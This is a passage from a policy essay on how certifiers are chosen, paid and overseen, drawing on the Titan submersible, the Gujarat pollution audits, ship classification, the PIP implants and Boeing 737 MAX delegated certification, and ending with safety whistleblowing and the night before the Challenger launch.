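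A society would probably also have asked for measurements of the carbon fibre before construction, which could have revealed the weakness that the Canadian laboratory found after the accident. A surveyor in the workshop might have seen staff grinding down wrinkles. The viewport was rated to 650 metres, or 1,000 according to the NTSB, which would have been another obstacle to classification. Neither agency, however, blames the viewport for the implosion.

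A classification society would have found it harder to catch the damage of July 2022. Owners have to tell their society about damage, but OceanGate might have told a surveyor that the hull had merely shifted in its frame. *Titan* then made its last three dives of the season within eight days, so an annual survey would probably have come too late to prevent them. A survey before the 2023 season might not have found the separated layers either, because OceanGate's staff considered ultrasonic inspection of such a thick hull impractical. More likely, a society would have objected to the design of a hull that nobody could inspect.

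A classification society might still have accepted carbon fibre. The Canadian estimate for a flawless cylinder suggests that *Titan*'s design might have worked with much better manufacturing, and a long test programme could have shown whether anyone could build it that well.

But a classification society can only refuse a certificate, and OceanGate was free to operate without one. The Bahamas insisted on classification, but the company still took passengers to the *Titanic* from Canada. Classification would probably have saved the five people aboard only if a government had also stopped *Titan* from sailing without it.

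## When the developer chooses and pays the certifier

If a government had required *Titan* to be classed, OceanGate could still have looked for the most lenient classification society the government would accept. Under the developer-pays model, a company seeking certification chooses its certifier and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. The model spares taxpayers the expense and lets a developer with an unusual design pick a certifier that understands it, but it also means that the certifier's income comes from the companies it is supposed to judge.

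### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier finds a serious fault and expects to lose the client if it insists on a repair. Let $F$ be the future fees from that client, $q$ the chance that someone later discovers the leniency, and $P$ the penalty, including fines, damages and business lost from other clients. Leniency pays when

$$F > qP$$

If a certifier would lose $500,000 in future fees by failing a product, and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught if it wrongly passes it, the penalty must exceed $5 million before honesty is the better choice financially. Charging the same fee for a pass and a fail, as UL did, does not remove the incentive to pass a bad product, because a disappointed client can take its next product elsewhere.

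A certifier can also be lenient by not checking thoroughly, which saves money and keeps the client. If skipping some tests saves another $100,000, the penalty has to exceed $6 million to deter it. This kind of leniency is harder to prove, since the certifier may not know about the fault.

Like a developer, a certifier cannot lose more than it has. In the first example, no penalty would deter a certifier worth $2 million unless the chance of detection exceeded 25 per cent.

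### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Under the original rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could lose their licence for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid them. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

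Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed a private auditor. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
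- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors that anyone might check. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

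Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard in about 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system strongly influenced the estimate. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduced it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

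The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Better audits changed behaviour at these plants, where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

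The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat issued a revised audit scheme in 2015 with randomly assigned auditors, set fees and re-checks.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after a college had re-checked one of their plants, which suggests that re-checks helped too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if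 auditors were not assigned at random.

### Choosing and paying

Later research has tried to separate the effect of choosing the certifier from the effect of paying it. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, ran a laboratory game in which some participants played firms and others auditors. The auditors saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad and then reported on it. Their reports were favourable 74 per cent of the time when the firm both chose and paid the auditor, 60 per cent when it only paid, and 64 per cent when it did neither.

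The firms could see auditors' past reports, and more than 80 per cent of the time they favoured auditors who had given good reports. The auditors seem to have felt that they owed something to the firms that chose them, but they did not seem to persuade themselves that those firms were better.

A second round of the experiment gave weaker results, with 69, 64 and 62 per cent of reports favourable, and these differences could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when the evidence was against the firm. Pensamiento and Valdés report that auditors chosen by the firm then still gave a good report 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for other auditors. The auditors were about 20 years old on average and were playing for tokens, so the result may not apply to an engineer whose employer depends on one large client. But it suggests that a developer could still pay for certification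 as long as somebody else chose the certifier.

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. From 2012, as each auditor's term ended, Italy chose the next one by lottery. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57 per cent to 1 per cent. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly because they collected more property tax. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed.

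Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that the towns' reported finances got worse. They also found fewer statistical signs of manipulated figures in towns with less social capital (roughly, civic trust). The two studies disagree about what happened to budget surpluses, but either result could come from stricter auditing, which might make a town collect its taxes or stop it from hiding a deficit. The Gujarat evidence is much easier to interpret because the researchers could compare the reports with the colleges' measurements.

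Beijing's carbon market moved in the opposite direction. For three years the city chose and paid the firms that verified companies' emissions, but in 2016 it told companies to choose and pay verifiers themselves. The average gap between companies' own figures and the verified ones stayed at 4 per cent, and companies did not switch to more lenient verifiers. A small gap alone is weak evidence, because a lenient verifier would accept the company's figure. But the city also had experts score every report and sent a second verifier to about a third of the companies, and found no manipulation. This is only one year of data, but it suggests that frequent re-checks can make up for some of the weaknesses of the developer-pays model.

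The record elsewhere in China is worse. Caixin's *Government Slams Carbon Emissions Trackers Over Data Fraud* (2022) reports that the environment ministry named four firms for faking emissions reports. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth describes provincial governments choosing verifiers on small budgets and preferring local agencies to better-qualified ones from other provinces. A government that wants cheap approvals for local industry may choose verifiers no better than those the industry would choose itself.

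### Changing class

A shipowner who dislikes a surveyor's demands can move the ship to another classification society. An owner might do this to avoid an expensive repair, and even the threat of moving could make a surveyor hesitate to require it. Owners also move for ordinary reasons, such as a sale or a wish to keep a whole fleet with one society, and societies compete for the business. ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs* tells owners that ABS is "mindful of the commercial pressures" they face and has streamlined its procedures.

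The members of IACS, the association of the largest societies, have agreed on rules to make this harder. IACS's *PR1A* (2021) sets out what the new society must do and what it must learn from the old one. According to ABS, the new society must notify the old society within two working days of the owner's written request. It then obtains the ship's survey status, its history and any outstanding conditions of class. Under European Union law, the new society may issue its certificates only after the owner has completed all overdue surveys and repairs.

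An owner therefore cannot easily escape a repair that a surveyor has already ordered. The rules do less about unrecorded faults, because an owner can still move to a society likely to find fewer of them. An owner can also move to a society outside IACS, although many insurers, charterers and flag states will not accept one.

### *Erika* and *Prestige*

In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was 24 years old and flew the Maltese flag. In 1998 it had moved from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. Less than three weeks before the sinking, a RINA surveyor in Sicily noticed corrosion but let the ship keep trading, with a closer inspection to follow in January.

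A Paris court convicted RINA of pollution in 2008, along with the oil company Total and others. It found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate carelessly and under commercial pressure. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The Paris court's finding is unusually direct evidence that a client's schedule influenced a certifier, although the change of classification society does not prove that the owner was looking for leniency.

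The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old Bahamian-flagged tanker, suffered hull damage in a storm off Spain in November 2002. Spain ordered it away from the coast, and six days later it broke up and sank, spilling more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had overseen major repairs in 2001 and surveyed the ship again six months before it sank. Spain sued the bureau in New York for about $1 billion. Spain lost in 2012, when an appeals court held that it had not produced enough evidence of recklessness by the bureau.

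These cases imply very different values of the penalty $P$. If a coastal state must prove recklessness, a society that was careless but not reckless may pay nothing. Even a $1 billion claim is a weak deterrent if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, because its expected cost is then only $100,000.

After the *Erika* sank, the European Union tightened its control of recognised organisations, the societies that inspect ships on behalf of governments. The European Commission now assesses each society at least every two years, using inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency, which the Union set up in response. Since 2009 the Commission has been able to fine a society up to 5 per cent of its relevant turnover, and it can also withdraw recognition. For a society with €1 billion of relevant turnover, the largest fine is €50 million. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected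 fine is €5 million, which would outweigh up to that amount in future fees from one owner.

The public can also judge classification societies by port inspection records. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European and Canadian port authorities publish lists of the ships they detain and note when a society shares responsibility for the fault. They rank societies on this record and use the rankings to help decide which ships to inspect more often. An owner who picks a lenient society can therefore expect more inspections and delays, which makes leniency less attractive to owners and more damaging to the society.

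### The PIP breast implants

The European Union also relies on private certifiers for medical devices. A manufacturer of a higher-risk device must get approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a member state has designated. The manufacturer can choose one in any member state. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it filled its breast implants with approved medical silicone, but it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or test the implants. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures, French government inspectors went to the factory and discovered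 the fraud.

PIP deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland, and no court found that the certifier knew about the unapproved silicone. But lawyers for a German patient argued that PIP's invoices would have shown that it was not buying the approved material. A certifier competing for clients has little reason to make unannounced visits or search invoices when the rules do not require it.

A French criminal court blamed PIP for the fraud and sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. PIP was bankrupt by then, so women seeking compensation turned to TÜV Rheinland.

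A certifier deciding in 2005 how carefully to inspect a factory could not have predicted how courts would later rule on its liability to patients. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later that year, but ruled in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a lower court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

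The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation requires certifiers, called notified bodies, to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of its product. Manufacturers may apply to only one notified body at a time for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to find a lenient one.

### When reputation keeps certifiers honest

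Defenders of the developer-pays model argue that certifiers have good reasons to be strict. A certificate is worth paying for only if insurers, customers or regulators trust it, and a certifier with many clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. Suppose a classification society expects $200 million in future profits and would lose 5 per cent of them, or $10 million, if someone exposed its leniency. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, its expected loss is $1 million before any fine, which is more than it would gain by keeping a client worth $500,000.

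There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms under the old system. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but a few were accurate and still found clients. Plants with fairly accurate auditors paid 12 per cent higher audit fees and received 22 per cent fewer costly penalties than plants with fairly inaccurate ones. With so few firms, the difference in fees could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that the regulator knew which auditors were good, so cleaner plants hired them to prove they were clean.

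Reputation works as a check on certifiers when the people relying on a certificate can tell good certifiers from bad ones and treat the clients of each differently. Insurers and port inspectors can do this in shipping because they see thousands of ships. A patient choosing a breast implant sees a CE mark, the European sign of compliance, and has probably never heard of the certifier behind it, called a notified body. Reputation also works poorly when failures are rare or take many years to appear, because a lenient certifier may keep a good name for decades.

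A firm's reputation may also matter less to the employee who handles the client than to the firm as a whole. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million. That was a tiny share of Andersen's revenue of about $9 billion a year, but it was very important to the office that did the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen lost its business within a year.

A certifier has a reason to be lenient if it needs the same developer to return every year, but a reason to be strict if it needs insurers to keep trusting it. A surveyor who has worked with a design for a long time is better at spotting changes in it, and replacing certifiers too often loses that advantage.

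### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy changes a different part of the leniency condition:

| Remedy | Effect on the certifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer wins clients | The assigned certifier may lack the right expertise |
| Pooled fees | The client cannot bargain over the fee | Does little if the client still chooses |
| Rotation | Less future income from any one client | The client may choose a lenient successor |
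| Re-inspection | Higher chance of detection | Expensive, and someone must check the second inspector |
| Liability | Larger penalty | Slow and uncertain, and limited by what the certifier can pay |
| Public records | A bad reputation costs more | Rare failures take years to show up |

Random assignment has the strongest evidence, but it works best where many certifiers can do the same job. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could measure smoke and waste water, whereas very few organisations can assess a new kind of pressure hull. In Italy, Vannutelli found that the benefits were greater when the assigned auditor had more expertise. In a specialised field, a regulator could choose from a short list of qualified certifiers instead of assigning one at random, as long as developers had no say in the choice.

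Rotation is easier to introduce. If the $500,000 client pays $50,000 a year for ten years, a certifier with two years left stands to lose just $100,000, and the necessary penalty falls from $5 million to $1 million. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings, so rotation does not work well when the client picks every successor.

Re-inspection is more likely to catch a certifier who is lenient repeatedly. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, a certifier who falsifies ten reports has an 11 per cent chance ($0.8^{10}$) of avoiding every re-check. Re-checks work for pollution readings because a second inspector can repeat the measurement. They are harder for a judgement about how a hull will age, because the second inspector may have to redo much of the analysis.

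Liability is probably better at making certifiers pay for obvious mistakes than at deterring subtle leniency. *The Wire* (2024), published by ITIC, an insurer of maritime professionals, describes a classification society that helped pay to replace a ship's glass because its surveyor had made a small and fairly clear mistake in missing the defect. After a disaster, the damages may be more than the certifier can pay, although insurance can make the money available. Fear of such damages may also drive good certifiers away from new technology.

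Public records cost little and support the other remedies. CDEI found that credible certification schemes in other industries are open about how they assess products and what they find. A useful record would include refusals, withdrawn applications and changes of certifier as well as certificates, because a list of certificates alone would not show that a developer had tried three certifiers before finding one that would grant a certificate.

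## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff grant approvals on its behalf, so the engineer who designs a system and the engineer who approves it may have the same employer. This provides less separation than using an outside certifier, even one that depends on the developer's fees. The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years, during which American flying became extremely safe. But in October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

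### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer must show through analysis and tests that a design meets the FAA's safety standards, and the FAA issues a type certificate if it decides the manufacturer has done so. The manufacturer also needs approval to produce the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery.

A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the review then focuses on the changes and the areas they affect. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was its 12th derivative, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from part of a modern rule on cockpit warnings,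 partly because of the cost. MAX pilots therefore lacked a central display, common on new airliners since 1982, that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first.

### Who makes the FAA's findings

Manufacturers' engineers know their own aircraft best, and the FAA has far too few staff to check everything itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

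The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who worked for manufacturers or as consultants, to act for it. Each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which delegates authority to a company. Boeing could then appoint its own "authorised representatives" with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw the company had 24 engineers, or one for every 62 representatives.

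Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This arrangement spared the specialists many routine questions, but an international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification for the FAA found that it prevented representatives from raising concerns freely.

Representatives could carry out inspections and tests and determine whether parts of the design complied with the rules. The FAA was supposed to keep novel and safety-critical work for itself, as well as the final decision on the type certificate, but it could delegate more tasks as a project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegating more can make sense once the regulator understands a design, but these tasks included safety documents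 on a flight-control system that the FAA did not understand.

### The first hazard assessment of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them off the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, the control column became easier to pull when it should have kept resisting smoothly. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

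Engineers rate a system like this by what would happen if it failed or activated at the wrong time. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. The last column below shows how often the usual limits would allow a failure in a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Rating | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failures allowed in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 12 a year |
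| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | About one every 8 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | About one every 830 years |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

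If Boeing had adopted that rating, it could not have relied on a single sensor, because under FAA guidance no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Four authorised representatives knew about the pilot's result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound familiar. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff were concerned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

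### A stronger system and a shorter manual

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when readings of both angle of attack and g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and removed the g-force condition. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it, so a faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

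Hours after two senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. Boeing told the agency that the system operated only far outside normal flight, and the FAA approved the removal. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions, but it found that the officials who approved the manual did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Removing MCAS from the manual undermined the hazard assessment, which relied on a quick response from pilots who now wouldn't know the system existed.

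Some of Boeing's representatives saw the danger. In 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In 2016, a representative raised the risk that it could activate repeatedly. Neither concern was shared outside Boeing or led to an adequate change in the design.

Boeing's lawyers told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, by name and as a new system. That seems to be true, and some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The international panel found that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. It thought that fully informed specialists would probably have asked for a formal study, which would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's controls.

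According to AVweb, the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established certification processes, but that weak guidance had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do. The crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting power to the stabiliser. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

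Lion Air was partly to blame. A mechanic had fitted the faulty refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and the photographs that supposedly documented the repair showed another aircraft. But aircraft designers have to expect some bad sensors and incomplete logs.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. The order did not mention MCAS. That December, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

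On 10 March 2019, another bad reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

### Pressure on the people who sign

Boeing had surveyed its authorised staff in November 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest. More than 520 people, about a third of the total, answered. Of those, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who reported pressure had felt it more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

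People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, and the survey does not show how many gave in. When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the results, he replied that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report pressure, but people who understood the procedure could still have been afraid to use it.

The FAA's safety staff described similar problems in a survey that ended in February 2020. Only a quarter responded, but 49 per cent of those who did doubted that the agency would act on safety concerns, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report them. The House investigation also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Taking certification work back from Boeing would therefore not have guaranteed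 independent decisions.

### What employees reported

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018, four months before the first crash. Pierson warned that exhausted employees under pressure to meet the schedule were bypassing established processes, and recommended stopping the production line. At a meeting in July, Pierson said that military operations would stop in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production, and Pierson retired that August.

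After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg and then to every member of Boeing's board. He wrote to the board less than three weeks before the Ethiopian crash, and it never replied. Pierson and his lawyers then wrote to the FAA three times, but the agency interviewed him only after he testified to Congress in December 2019.

Pierson knew nothing about MCAS, and investigators found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. But his warning has looked more important since January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Renton had removed the plug to make a repair, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the removal.

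The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in an audit of the production line. The FAA received more than 100 reports from Boeing whistleblowers in the first five months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The rise probably reflects publicity and greater confidence that someone would listen, as well as any new problems.

In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that workers were forcing together sections of the 787's fuselage and leaving gaps that could shorten its life. He also described retaliation. Boeing rejected the technical claims and said its tests had found no such fatigue. Outsiders could not settle the dispute from the testimony alone, but the FAA was already investigating because Salehpour had taken the claims to the agency in January.

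### The 2020 reform and the expert panel

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It changed several of the arrangements that had let the facts about MCAS stay inside Boeing:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit.
- Companies may not interfere with these employees' work for the FAA or stop them from talking to it.
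- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

The last two points address the ten-second simulator result most directly. Under the new law, Boeing would have had to justify its assumption about pilots to the FAA before its own staff could approve a system that depended on that assumption.

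The DOT Office of Inspector General's February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 more recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The inspector general still doubted that the agency could spot the next high-risk problem at Boeing.

The 2020 law also created an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at Boeing, which reported 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. Boeing had already reorganised its delegated unit, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still affect representatives' pay and furlough ranking. The law forbids a company to punish a representative, but it is hard to prove that a small pay rise was meant as punishment.

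### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency. According to the FAA (2026), the two produced comparable findings about production quality, so the agency let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the production limit had also risen to 47 a month.

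The alternating weeks were a sensible trial, because they gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's. But Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers' most revealing checks were the ones the auditors did not expect.

The trial also tested only the final check on finished aircraft. Airways notes that airworthiness certificates are separate from approval of the type design, which included MCAS. Even the FAA's own final checks can miss serious defects. The Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory in 2023, when only the FAA could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and its missing bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall. This supports the FAA's plan to move inspectors to earlier stages of production.

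The smaller MAX-7 is a better guide to how design approval has changed. The FAA certified it on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilots' reactions and cockpit alerts. It also required better alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. Fixing that fault caused part of the delay. Separately, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in November 2026 the FAA still had to complete an audit before deliveries from Boeing's new 737 production line could begin.

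### How much to delegate

The practical case for delegation is strong. If the FAA took back even half the work of Boeing's 1,500 representatives, it would need hundreds more engineers, and many of the best candidates already work for manufacturers. Its specialists would also spend much of their time on familiar parts that have caused no trouble for decades.

Supporters of delegation can also point to the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. The record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but it is weaker evidence of how well the FAA certifies new designs, because it also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and most of the flights used designs that had been in service for years. It also leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, although the aircraft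 were American and the FAA had certified the design.

Boeing's representatives had the expertise to find some of the important weaknesses in MCAS, but they failed as a source of information for the FAA because they worked for Boeing, had little direct contact with the agency and often had no duty to pass on what they knew. Aviation's record is therefore more mixed than Brundage and colleagues suggest when they cite other industries' experience to reject the idea of AI companies "checking their own homework".

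Limiting delegation to routine work is sensible only if the regulator can tell what is routine. The FAA delegated approval of MCAS after Boeing presented it as a modest addition to an existing system. In 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned that auditing delegated work afterwards was unlikely to catch unsafe designs. A regulator needs enough engineers of its own to decide at the start which systems are dangerous, and to reassess a system whenever the manufacturer makes it more powerful.

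## How safety concerns are reported and what happens to those who report them

A regulator can only reassess a system if it knows the system has changed, but the warnings about MCAS stayed inside Boeing. An employee who sees a danger often has to guess who can both understand it and stop the work.

### Where a warning can go

An employee can report a safety concern to a manager or an internal safety office, to a confidential body with no power to punish anyone, to the regulator, or to the public.

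| Route | What the reporter gives | Who checks it | Who can stop the work | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management or internal safety office | A name and full technical detail | Colleagues and managers | Managers, at once | The people who would have to accept the delay judge the warning |
| Confidential body | A description, and a name that the body later removes | Outside specialists | Nobody at the body, which can only alert others | Too slow for an emergency |
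| Regulator | Usually a name, with documents or a place to look | Inspectors with legal powers | The regulator, within its jurisdiction | Too few staff, or doubt about whose job it is |
| Public | An account or documents for a journalist or legislator | Journalists and outside experts | Nobody directly | Outsiders struggle to verify technical claims, and the reporter has the least legal protection |

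Most warnings should start with management, because managers have the drawings and can halt a test within minutes. An internal safety office adds some independence if it reports to someone other than the project's manager. Neither is much use when the head of the organization has already decided to go ahead, as David Lochridge found at OceanGate, so employees need other ways to report concerns.

Some employers try to restrict where employees can report concerns. The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC) investigates reprisals against federal employees, and OSC (2025) describes an Army employee who raised concerns about security procedures. The employee alleged that the Army responded with a suspension and an order to raise such concerns only through the chain of command. The order violated the employee's rights. In a settlement, the Army withdrew the suspension and issued a notice of those rights.

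Going public can work when nobody else will listen, but it is risky because the law may not protect people who do it. In 2011 a US appeals court ruled that the main law protecting people who report corporate fraud did not cover two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to a newspaper. The law covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

### The night before the *Challenger* launch

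On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that night's argument from testimony.

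The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had got past the first of the two seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned that the cold would make the rubber harder and slower to seal. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

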